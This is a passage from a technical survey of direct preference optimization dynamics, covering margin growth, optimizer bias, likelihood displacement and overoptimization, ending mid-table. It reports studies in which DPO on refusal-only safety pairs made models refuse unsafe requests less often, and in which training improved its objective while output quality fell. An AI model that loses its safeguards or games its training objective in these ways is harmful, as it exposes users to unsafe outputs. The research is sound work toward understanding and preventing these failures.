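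### What Sasaki and Sato measured

Sasaki and Sato tracked the accumulated weights A_i in real DPO runs with 1,000 pairs each. If all pairs counted equally, the top 10% would hold 10% of the total weight.

| Model and data | Share held by the top 10% of pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Anthropic Helpful and Harmless | 10.9% after 1 epoch, 28.8% after 100, 39.6% after 1,000 |
| GPT-2 Medium, same data | 11.0% after 1 epoch, 32.3% after 100, 43.7% after 1,000 |
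| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 11.8% after 1 epoch, 41.8% after 2, 52.5% after 3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 11.2% after 1 epoch, 39.9% after 2, 43.8% after 3 |

The weights became as concentrated in the larger models after two or three epochs as they did in GPT-2 after hundreds, so concentration does not require very long runs. But after one epoch the weights were still almost uniform in all four models. A developer who makes a single pass through this much data therefore stops close to the first row of the two-pair table, where the update is roughly the plain average of all the pairs' features and the maximum-margin direction has had very little influence.

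The theory predicts this concentration, but it is weak evidence for the theory's main claim. Any loss whose gradient shrinks on pairs the model already ranks well would concentrate the update on the difficult pairs, whatever direction the model's weights eventually took. Also, the A_i are the coefficients of the update only if the features stay fixed and the optimizer is plain gradient descent.

A direct test, which needn't take much computation, would compare the actual change in the weights with the maximum-margin direction. Dohmatob (2020), in *Implicit bias of any algorithm*, proves an inequality that bounds the distance between the two directions in terms of their difference in margin. If the smallest margin along the current direction is within 1% of the best possible, the two unit vectors are at most 0.2 apart. For 100 pairs, one can find the best possible margin from the 100-by-100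 table of inner products between their feature vectors.

Sasaki and Sato use this table to calculate an upper bound on the number of support pairs. The bound is the table's largest eigenvalue divided by the square of the maximum margin γ. They report bounds of 14.6 for GPT-2 Small and 11.3 for GPT-2 Medium, and conclude that at most 14 and 11 of the 100 pairs, respectively, are support pairs.

These values cannot be correct for the quantity as the paper defines it. Each of the 100 pairs has a feature vector with a component of at least γ along the maximum-margin direction, so the sum of these vectors has a length of at least 100γ. The largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of this sum divided by the number of pairs, or at least 100γ². The ratio is therefore at least 100, so the bound never excludes any pairs. The same argument applies to the margin of the actual training run, which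 the paper uses in place of γ. The reported values must come from an error or from some other quantity, perhaps one based on margins of the trained network instead of the fixed features.

There can be many support pairs even when most of the weight is concentrated on a few of them. In the two-pair example, both pairs are support pairs, although one ends up with 90% of the accumulated weight. More generally, if the feature vectors are all at right angles to one another, every pair is a support pair, however unequal the weights. Something close to this is possible when the model has far more parameters than there are pairs.

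Sasaki and Sato also recorded log-probabilities for GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs. The average log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses was 11.7 after one epoch, 54.0 after 100 and 128.6 after 1,000. Both responses became less likely, the rejected ones much more so. The gap grew faster than the theorem would suggest. Under logarithmic growth, it should have increased about half as much between epochs 100 and 1,000 as between epochs 1 and 100, but it increased by 74.6, compared with 42.3. Features that change during training could cause this, as could an adaptive optimizer.

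They originally asked why DPO changes so few of a model's parameters. They point out that the two responses in a pair often share many tokens, especially near the beginning, and argue that the gradients for these tokens cancel in Φ_i. In one representative feature vector from each of five models, ranging from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, over 90% of the entries were close to zero, compared with 4–20% for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response alone.

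If updates are sparse, separately trained models should be easier to merge by adding their weight changes. On GPT-2, the update for one preference task overlapped 11 to 35 times less with the features of another task under DPO than under supervised fine-tuning. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because only the DPO features contain the factor β. Two other comparisons avoid this problem. Among the 1% of parameters with the largest average features, the overlap between tasks was 11–25% under DPO and 49–68% under fine-tuning. Merging a helpfulness model with a harmlessness model lowered the helpfulness score by 0.027 under DPO and 0.110 under fine-tuning.

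### Deep networks without the linear approximation

Another line of theory describes how the weights behave as they grow to infinity, but only for homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by a positive factor c multiplies its output by c^L. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), networks with the common ReLU activation, max(0, z), are homogeneous if they have no skip connections and no bias terms after the first hidden layer.

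Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved a counterpart of the linear theorem for these networks in 2019, and Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky showed in 2020 that the direction of the weights converges. The result is weaker than for linear models because the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin (it is a "KKT point") but, according to the survey, is not necessarily the actual maximum.

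Transformers are not homogeneous, because they have skip connections, normalization layers and softmax attention. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory for homogeneous networks to those that behave almost homogeneously once the weights are large. These can include skip connections and many common activations. The theorems assume the exponential loss and apply only after training has reached a sufficiently small loss. They do not cover normalization layers or softmax attention, because the outputs of these components stay bounded however large the weights get.

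In a network of degree M, Cai and colleagues find that the length of the weight vector grows only like (log t)^(1/M). The margin scales with the M-th power of that length, so it still grows like log t. The margins of a deep network can therefore keep growing even when its weights barely grow. For example, ResNet-50, an image network with 50 layers, has degree 50 in their analysis without batch normalization, and doubling all its margins takes an increase of only about 1.4% in the length of the weight vector.

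These theorems concern the direction of the full weight vector, including what the model learned in pretraining, whereas the linear approximation concerns only the direction of the change since pretraining. In a short DPO run, the starting weights make up nearly all of that vector, so training ends even further from the limit for the full weights than from the limit for the change.

### Adam, Muon and small batches

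Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. In a simulation by Soudry and colleagues, Adam had not converged to the same direction as gradient descent even after two million epochs. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) shows that for linear models, with learning rates that shrink towards zero but have an infinite sum, Adam maximizes the smallest margin relative to the largest absolute weight (the ℓ∞ norm) rather than the Euclidean length of the weights.

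Adam divides each gradient by its recent size. When the learning rate is small, this leaves little of the gradient except its sign, so every parameter moves at about the same speed. In the two-pair example, this gives the direction (0.71, 0.71) from the first step, and the hard pair no longer receives most of the movement. That direction has the largest possible ℓ∞ margin, but so does every other direction with w₂ between w₁/3 and w₁.

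Adam also changes how fast the margins grow. In gradient descent, the steps shrink with the gradients, so the margins grow only logarithmically. Adam rescales the gradients, so its steps don't shrink in this way. At t = 5 in the example, gradient descent has margins of 1.5 and 3.7, whereas steps that use only the signs of the gradients give 5 and 15. Zhang and colleagues prove a matching upper bound on the loss, which falls exponentially in the sum of the learning rates. The logarithmic growth that makes unbounded margins look harmless is thus a property of plain gradient descent. Under Adam, the learning-rate schedule is the main limit on how far the weights go.

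In practice, Adam also adds a small stability constant, usually about 10⁻⁸, to the number it divides by. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, Adam divides every entry by nearly the same number, so it behaves like gradient descent and heads for the Euclidean maximum margin. Zhang and colleagues leave the constant out of their analysis because training seldom lasts that long. This is reasonable, though a large model may reach that stage earlier than a small one. If a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over 8 billion parameters, each entry is only about 10⁻⁵, and a thousandfold reduction makes it about as small as the constant.

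Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, find the same effect in Muon, a newer optimizer that sets all the singular values of each update matrix to 1. In its exact form, Muon maximizes the margin relative to the largest singular value of the weights. The practical version approximates the exact update with five rounds of a polynomial and adds a stability constant of 10⁻⁷. Wu and colleagues prove that on linear models the practical version has the same limit as gradient descent, because it multiplies the gradients by a fixed factor when they are tiny. Removing the stability constant doesn't restore the exact form's limit. In one of their examples, five rounds without it lead to a direction that maximizes neither exact Muon's margin nor gradient descent's.

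The theorem for an idealized optimizer may therefore describe the useful part of a run better than the theorem for the real one, because training stops before the real optimizer reaches its limit. Experiments on small networks in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) support this. The paper extends the idealized results for both optimizers to homogeneous networks with smooth activations, assuming that the direction converges. Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalized gradient descent had the largest Euclidean margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and a related sign-based method the largest ℓ∞ margins. For every optimizer, the direction was already within a cosine of 0.99 of its final value halfway through training.

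Small batches do not change the limit of plain gradient descent if the step size is small enough, but methods that normalize their steps are less robust to them. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) constructs a separable dataset of two examples on which sign descent with a batch size of one never classifies both correctly, whatever the step sizes. Each step uses only the sign of a single example's gradient, so at a given step size, large and small gradients change the weights by the same amount.

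Momentum helps because it averages over recent batches before the normalization. Li and colleagues prove that it leads to an approximately maximum margin if the averaging is long enough. With 1,000 batches per epoch, their condition requires a momentum coefficient within about 10⁻⁹ of 1, whereas typical values are 0.9 or 0.95. The condition is probably much stricter than necessary, since a coefficient of 0.99 was enough in their simulation with only ten batches per epoch. Variance reduction, which corrects each batch's gradient with an occasional gradient over the whole dataset, restores the full-batch limit for any batch size, but more slowly.

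Without either remedy, normalized steps with a batch size of one can converge to an average over all the examples rather than to the maximum-margin solution, as Li and colleagues show on a specially constructed dataset. Common types of example then count more than rare ones, and difficult examples get no extra weight. If DPO behaved like this, its final direction would follow the most frequent kind of pair, which is nearly the opposite of what the maximum-margin theory predicts. Nobody has shown which description fits a typical DPO run, with Adam, momentum and a few dozen pairs per batch.

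### Good rankings and bad probabilities

The maximum-margin direction is often a good one to end up with. A large smallest margin means that modest changes to the features don't reverse any ranking, and this can carry over to new data. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs, far beyond the point where it fitted its training set:

| Epoch | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
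| Length of weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |

The error on new images fell while the loss on them more than doubled. This can happen because the direction of the weight vector determines which answer gets the highest probability, and its length determines how high that probability is. Soudry and colleagues prove for linear models that if the maximum-margin direction gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as log t, where t is the number of gradient descent steps.

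The same thing can happen to DPO's predicted preferences. Suppose the direction has stopped changing and ranks 90% of new pairs correctly, and for simplicity let all the margins have the same size. At a size of 2.2, the model predicts each preference with 90% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated, and the average loss is 0.33. As the margins grow, the model still ranks the same pairs correctly, but its confidence rises to 99.3% at a size of 5 and 99.995% at 10, and the loss rises to 0.51 and then 1.0.

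How good this direction is depends on the labels, though. Support pairs are the hardest pairs to separate, and a wrongly labelled pair is often among them. Suppose that politeness favours the chosen response in 99 pairs and, because of a labelling mistake, the rejected response in one, and that the chosen response happens to have some faint, irrelevant trait in all 100. The maximum-margin direction ignores politeness and relies on the trait, since this is the only way to give the mislabelled pair a positive margin while keeping the other margins positive. During gradient descent, the weight on politeness rises quickly and then levels off, while the weight on the trait keeps growing without limit. A short run would learn mostly politeness, which is a reason not to want training to approach the limit when labels are noisy.

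Soudry and colleagues advise developers to judge a classifier by its validation error, even when its validation loss is rising. This is sensible for a classifier because multiplying all the weights by ten changes none of its answers. But a language model trained with DPO samples its answers from its probabilities, which depend on the length of the weight vector as well as its direction. In the log-linear case, moving the weights a distance s from the reference model's in the unit direction u multiplies the reference probability of every response by exp(s u·φ(x,y)), up to normalization. As s grows, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the response with the highest score u·φ(x,y), even if that response never appeared in a preference pair.

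## Where the probability goes as the margin grows

The DPO loss does not determine where probability goes when the gap between two responses widens. Suppose there are three possible responses and β = 0.1. The table shows three policies with the same log-ratio gap.

| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Rejected | 0.3 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 | 0.000001 |
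| Third response, in no pair | 0.4 | 0.3994 | 0.6997 | 0.998999 |
| Log-ratio gap h | 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The probability of the chosen response doubles under policy A, stays the same under B and falls almost to zero under C. Policy C is an example of likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the loss but also the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), who use the term in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that displacement is a particular risk in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct.

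If the gap grows without limit, the probability of the rejected response must fall towards zero. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so raising the probability of the chosen response can add at most −log π_ref(y_w|x) to the gap, which is 1.2 in this example. Any further increase has to come from lowering the probability of the rejected response.

### Optima outside the data

Fisch and colleagues show in their Corollary 1 that a policy can minimize the loss while giving the chosen responses very little probability. They assume, as in their result on infinite odds, that no response appears in more than one pair and that each has its own parameter. They also assume that the reference gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The global minimizers are then the policies that, in the limit, give no probability to the rejected responses and some probability, however small, to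 every chosen one. A policy that puts 99.9999% of its probability on responses that appear in no pair can meet this condition, whatever the value of β.

The corollary describes which policies have the lowest loss, but not which of them training reaches. If each response has its own parameter, a logit (the score that the softmax function turns into a probability), gradient descent raises the logits of the chosen responses, lowers those of the rejected ones and leaves the rest unchanged. The probability of every chosen response then rises relative to that of every response outside the data. Probability can move from responses in the data to responses outside it during training only if responses share parameters.

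### A model that only counts words

Fisch and colleagues study sharing in a bag-of-words model, which has one weight per token and draws each token of a response independently. The log-probability of a response with n tokens is the sum of their weights minus n times a normalizing constant. If both responses have the same length, the constant cancels from the gap, and every training step changes the weights in proportion to

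Δ = (token counts of y_w) − (token counts of y_l).

Suppose the chosen response is "yes it really is", the rejected one is "no it really is", and the vocabulary consists of these five words, all equally likely at the start. After some training, "yes" has a weight of τ, "no" has −τ and the other three still have 0. As training continues, τ grows without limit.

| τ | Gap h | Chosen | Rejected | "yes yes yes yes" |
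|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0020 | 0.00027 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.00060 | 0.000011 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.00000028 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.92 |

The chosen response becomes slightly more likely at first and then loses almost all its probability. It contains "it", "really" and "is" as well as "yes", and those three words become less likely as "yes" becomes more likely. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the chosen response's probability falls throughout training, and that the probability moves to strings that repeat the token with the largest entry in Δ. The decline is fastest when the two responses are nearly alike. Stopping training early enough to limit the decline for such pairs may mean the model learns too little from pairs that differ more.

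A real language model takes the preceding words into account, so it need not produce four yeses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fall in the chosen response's probability can be desirable when the best response is missing from the data. Suppose three equally likely responses have quality scores of 1, 2 and 3, the second is preferred to the first in the only training pair, and the model has a single weight, on quality. When that weight reaches 3, the chosen response's probability has fallen from 0.33 to 0.05, but the best response's has risen to 0.95. Whether displacement does harm depends on whether the shared feature shifts probability to better or worse responses outside the data.

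### Gradient entanglement

In a neural network, responses share nearly all their parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, calculate what one small step on a pair does to each response. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x). To first order,

change in log π(y_w|x) = C(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l),

change in log π(y_l|x) = C(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²),

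where C is the step size times βσ(−m). The gap changes by the difference, C‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. But each response's own change depends on the other's gradient through the inner product g_w·g_l. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

The chosen response loses probability when g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². If g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and the cosine between them is 0.6, the inner product is 1.2. The chosen response's log-probability then falls by 0.2C and the rejected response's by 2.8C. With a cosine of 0.4, the chosen response's log-probability would rise by 0.2C instead. If the cosine is 0.6 but the lengths are swapped, both responses become more likely, which is a problem if training is meant to suppress an unsafe rejected response.

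Yuan and colleagues trained models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries both ended higher in one run and both ended lower in another. They find that the rejected summary's gradient is often the larger of the two, which makes it more likely that both log-probabilities fall. β appears only in C, so for given gradients it affects how much the log-probabilities change but not whether they rise or fall.

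### Why "No" over "Never" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the model's vectors. A language model computes a hidden vector from the text so far. A token's logit is the inner product of this hidden vector with the token's own vector, called its unembedding. Training on a pair of single-token responses moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

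In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate of each unembedding stands for negation and the second for mildness, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.2, −1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). The direction from "Never" to "No" is (−0.2, 1). Adding this vector to the hidden vector changes the logit of "No" by −0.2, that of "Never" by −1.24 and that of "Yes" by +0.2. The logit of "Yes" rises because "No" has a lower negation value than "Never", so a step away from "Never" is also a small step towards "Yes". If training moves only the hidden vector and continues for long enough, "Yes" becomes the most probable of the three.

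Razin and colleagues found a similar effect in real models. They ran DPO on one prompt at a time with single-token responses and averaged the results over ten prompts. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this displacement was benign because the probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes".

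Their main experiment, on safety, used two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

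| Refusal rate on the training prompts | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

The models became less safe even though the data rewarded only refusals, and refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. But when DPO used a second set of safety data, with human-labeled responses from many different models, the chosen responses became more likely and refusals did not decline.

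Razin and colleagues use a similarity score to find the harmful pairs. They sum the hidden vectors along each response, giving H_w for the chosen response and H_l for the rejected one, and compute H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖². Yuan and colleagues' condition has the same form but uses gradients instead of hidden vectors. On subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and became more likely in subsets with low scores. Earlier work had suggested that the number of edits separating two responses caused displacement, but this number did not predict it.

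When they trained on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusal rates rose. This worked better than adding a supervised term on the chosen responses. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. The remedy therefore requires discarding most of the data, at least when a model generates both responses itself and the two are similar.

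### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a mechanism that comes from the softmax function and does not require the responses to be similar. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability reduces that token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens get the largest boost. The table shows one step of size 1 that lowers the log-probability of token D, with the logits as free parameters.

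| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.893 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.068 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.038 |
| D (pushed down) | 0.01 | 0.002 |

Token D had a probability of only 0.01, yet A gains 0.093, mostly from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for logistic regression that the most likely alternative always gains probability, and find that the effect tends to be strongest when the distribution is already peaked and the rejected token is already unlikely. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves that such a step never raises the entropy among the remaining tokens. If those tokens start out equally likely, they remain so.

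DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which has the opposite effect on the other logits. If the logits are free parameters, the two effects on the other tokens cancel exactly where both responses continue from the same text. After the first token that differs, the responses no longer share a context, so no upward push offsets the downward one. Real networks don't follow this pattern exactly, as Ren and Sutherland acknowledge, because an update in one context also changes predictions in others.

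They trained models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families on 5,000 pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and ChatGPT's rephrasings of both all became less likely. To find out where the probability had gone, they took the most likely next tokens at each position along the chosen response and added up their log-probabilities. This total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. These tokens do not necessarily form a response the model would write, but the rise shows that its next-token predictions became much more concentrated.

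As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that DPO would no longer lower the probability of text that was already very unlikely. After four epochs of DPO, this model's answers beat those from the ordinary pipeline in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

### Responses that nobody compared

Displacement can move a policy far from its reference even when every observed gap is correct. Song and colleagues prove this for data that lack coverage, where the reference policy that generates the pairs gives some possible responses zero probability. They assume that DPO has learned the true rewards almost perfectly on the responses the reference can produce, and that these rewards are bounded, so no gap has to be infinite.

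Their proof needs only three responses. The reference gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0, and the first two both have a reward of 0. With β = 0.1, suppose that DPO underestimates both rewards by 0.01. Each response's probability is then 0.5 · e^(−0.1), or about 0.452. The difference between the two rewards is still exactly right, but the remaining probability of about 0.095 must go to the third response. The reverse KL is then infinite, because the policy gives positive probability to a response that the reference never produces. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

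A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a real model's KL stays finite, but it can still be large. If the third response had a reference probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, which is not unusual for a long string, the KL in this example would be about 10.6.

Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model does not have this problem as long as the rewards stay between −R′ and R′. The reference policy scores at least −R′ on the full objective, since its KL is zero. The best policy must score at least as high, so R′ − β · KL ≥ −R′, and its KL is at most 2R′/β. This works because the objective measures the KL on the policy's own responses, including those that aren't in any pair.

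Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the usual KL penalty and one that counts only the responses in the data lead to the same DPO loss. In the KL, a response whose probability is t times its reference value contributes π_ref · t log t, which is negative for t between 0 and 1 and lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Over all responses, these terms add up to at least zero. If the sum includes only the compared responses, it can be negative, and it is lowest when each has about 37% of its reference probability. Pipano and colleagues prove that every optimum of the objective with this restricted penalty lowers the compared responses' probabilities at least that far, provided that some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. This condition is easy to meet when the data contain two responses per prompt,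 but the result applies to optima and not to the course of training.

### Keeping the chosen response up

The equations of Yuan and colleagues imply a condition for raising the chosen response while lowering the rejected one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive it for losses that may weight the two pushes differently. Let r be the weight on the chosen response divided by the weight on the rejected one, and let ρ be the cosine between the gradients. If ρ is positive, the condition is

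ρ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖ ≤ r ≤ (1/ρ)‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖.

Both responses lose probability when r is below this band, and both gain when r is above it. DPO always has r = 1. If the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of ρ = 0.6, the band runs from 1.2 to 3.3, so DPO is slightly below it and the chosen response loses probability. The band narrows as the responses become more alike, and shrinks to a single value when ρ reaches 1.

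Chen and colleagues rescale the two pushes during training so that r stays near the middle of the band, at ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖. With Mistral-7B, this raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. Much of that gain came from repairing a run that had gone badly wrong, since the score on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, rose from 22.7% to 60.9%. With Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary DPO had worked, the average rose by only 0.5. The condition also covers only one pair at one moment, so it doesn't predict the effect of other pairs or which unrelated responses gain probability.

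Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, address squeezing by weakening the push on rejected responses that are already unlikely. They multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate,

g = σ(50 · [s − 0.1]),

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.007 at s = 0. The table shows average changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M, trained on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data.

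| Method | Change in gap | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gradient-gated DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO and the gated method reached the same gap, but the probability of the chosen response fell under IPO and rose under the gated method, much as in the three-response example. Mouiche and Bahi also tested Ren and Sutherland's extra fine-tuning stage. With it, unrelated responses fell by 20.27 instead of 27.55, but it did not help the chosen responses, which fell by 12.20.

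*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. A regularizer aimed at these tokens kept the chosen responses at roughly their original likelihood under DPO.

### Displacement without divergence, and the reverse

Displacement can happen even when the optimum is finite. The chosen response can lose probability on the first step, when the gap is zero and the loss cannot yet reflect where the optimum lies. IPO has a finite target, yet the chosen responses became slightly less likely in Mouiche and Bahi's run, and Razin and colleagues found catastrophic displacement with IPO too.

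The gap can also diverge without displacement. Chen and colleagues' rescaling changes the balance between the two pushes but leaves the DPO loss as it is, so the gap still has no finite optimum even if the chosen response never loses probability. Mouiche and Bahi's gate never closes completely, so it slows the growth of the gap without limiting it. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, reports a DPO run in which the implicit reward ended at about +2 for the chosen responses and −25 for the rejected ones. The positive reward means that the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model, so by Razin and colleagues' definition no displacement had occurred over the run as a whole. The paper describes the result as displacement because the chosen reward had been higher earlier in training.

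Divergence makes displacement worse by giving it more time. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on TL;DR for four epochs, and 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch lost more in each of the next three. In the example with gradient lengths of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, the chosen response loses 0.2 units of log-probability for every 2.6 units added to the gap. If those gradients stayed the same, stopping at a gap of 10 would limit the loss to about 0.8, whereas letting the gap grow without limit would drive the chosen response's probability toward zero.

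## What training runs show about margins, quality and calibration

The proof that margins diverge assumes that training never stops. Developers usually stop a DPO run after one to three passes through the data, when the margin on a typical pair is still modest. In the Pythia-410M run by Mouiche and Bahi, the average gap grew by 14.45. At β = 0.1, that would give a margin of 1.4 and a predicted preference of 0.81. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) made at least five passes over a small dataset and reports margins between 2.8 and 5.1, or predictions between 0.94 and 0.994.

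The easiest pairs reach much larger margins. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one pass of 187 steps, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The largest margin on the training pairs was 36.7. If this is the margin m in the DPO loss, the weight on that pair had fallen to about 10⁻¹⁶, so the pair had almost no further effect on training. With the same settings on 3,000 pairs from the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data, the largest margin was only 9.0. Most pairs' weights are nowhere near zero after one pass, which fits Sasaki and Sato's finding that the accumulated weights are still almost uniform by then.

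Even so, Tang's smallest margin, 2.83 at β = 0.2, multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by 1.4 million. A run could therefore damage the model while its margins are still far from infinite.

### Quality can peak within the first pass

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for this damage. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries from TL;DR, after supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset. Each run lasted one epoch, or about 720 steps, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. They used seven values of β and three losses, which in terms of the margin m are:

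- DPO, −log σ(m), which pushes the margin wider at every finite value.
- IPO, (m − 1)², which pushes the margin towards 1 and pulls it back if it goes beyond.
- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), max(0, 1 − m), which pushes the margin up to 1 and then stops.

GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. For all three losses, the model's win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. This is overoptimization, where training keeps improving its objective while the responses get worse. When β was small, most runs with the 6.9B model reached their best win rate in the first quarter of the epoch, and their win rate then fell as the KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model, and its win rate fell almost immediately.

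IPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO at the same β and lost less quality. With the 6.9B model, it showed little or no overoptimization. SLiC did about as badly as DPO even though it has a finite target, which is some evidence against the idea that unbounded margins caused the decline. However, a margin of 1 requires a gap of 1/β, which is 100 when β = 0.01. A policy can deteriorate well before the gap gets that large, and a finite target offers no protection until then. IPO may have done better because its push weakens steadily as the gap approaches the target, whereas SLiC's stays at full strength until the gap reaches it.

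The shape of the decline resembles an earlier result for reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a fixed reward model play the part of human judges and trained policies against a second, imperfect reward model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the score from the simulated judges followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

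which rises to a peak at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the same curve to their win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support a peak without favouring this formula, and they don't show that the two kinds of training fail for the same reason.

With 256 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the exact peak of any single run is uncertain. The pattern is more convincing because it recurred across losses and model sizes, and with Gemma-2-2B on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data. Penalizing length didn't remove it. But all of these models are small by current standards, and the larger ones were less affected.

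### Loss, accuracy and margin are poor guides

In pretraining, a lower loss usually means a better model, but Rafailov and colleagues found that under DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin) predicted the win rate. Under IPO, accuracy had a weak positive relationship with the win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. The relationship disappeared among models of the same size.

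Accuracy is a weaker measure than it sounds. As *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* points out, it counts how often the policy has raised the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference. The chosen response may still be the less likely of the two, and both may have lost probability. The paper also shows how loosely the loss controls accuracy on new pairs:

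shortfall in accuracy ≤ √2 · √(excess loss),

where both quantities are measured from the best achievable value. To guarantee an accuracy within 5 percentage points of the best, the expected loss has to be within 0.00125 of its minimum. An excess loss of 0.02 would allow a shortfall of 20 points.

Tang shows how misleading these statistics can be for an agent that uses tools. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, handled simulated customer-service tasks in four domains. Tang compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, found a point where they took different actions, and made the successful action the chosen response. This gave 161 pairs. Tang then evaluated 16 DPO configurations and gives details of three:

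| β | Learning rate | Steps | Margin | Accuracy on pairs | Implicit reward of chosen | Effect on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 2.83 | 93% | +0.03 | Average score rose from 0.338 to 0.355 |
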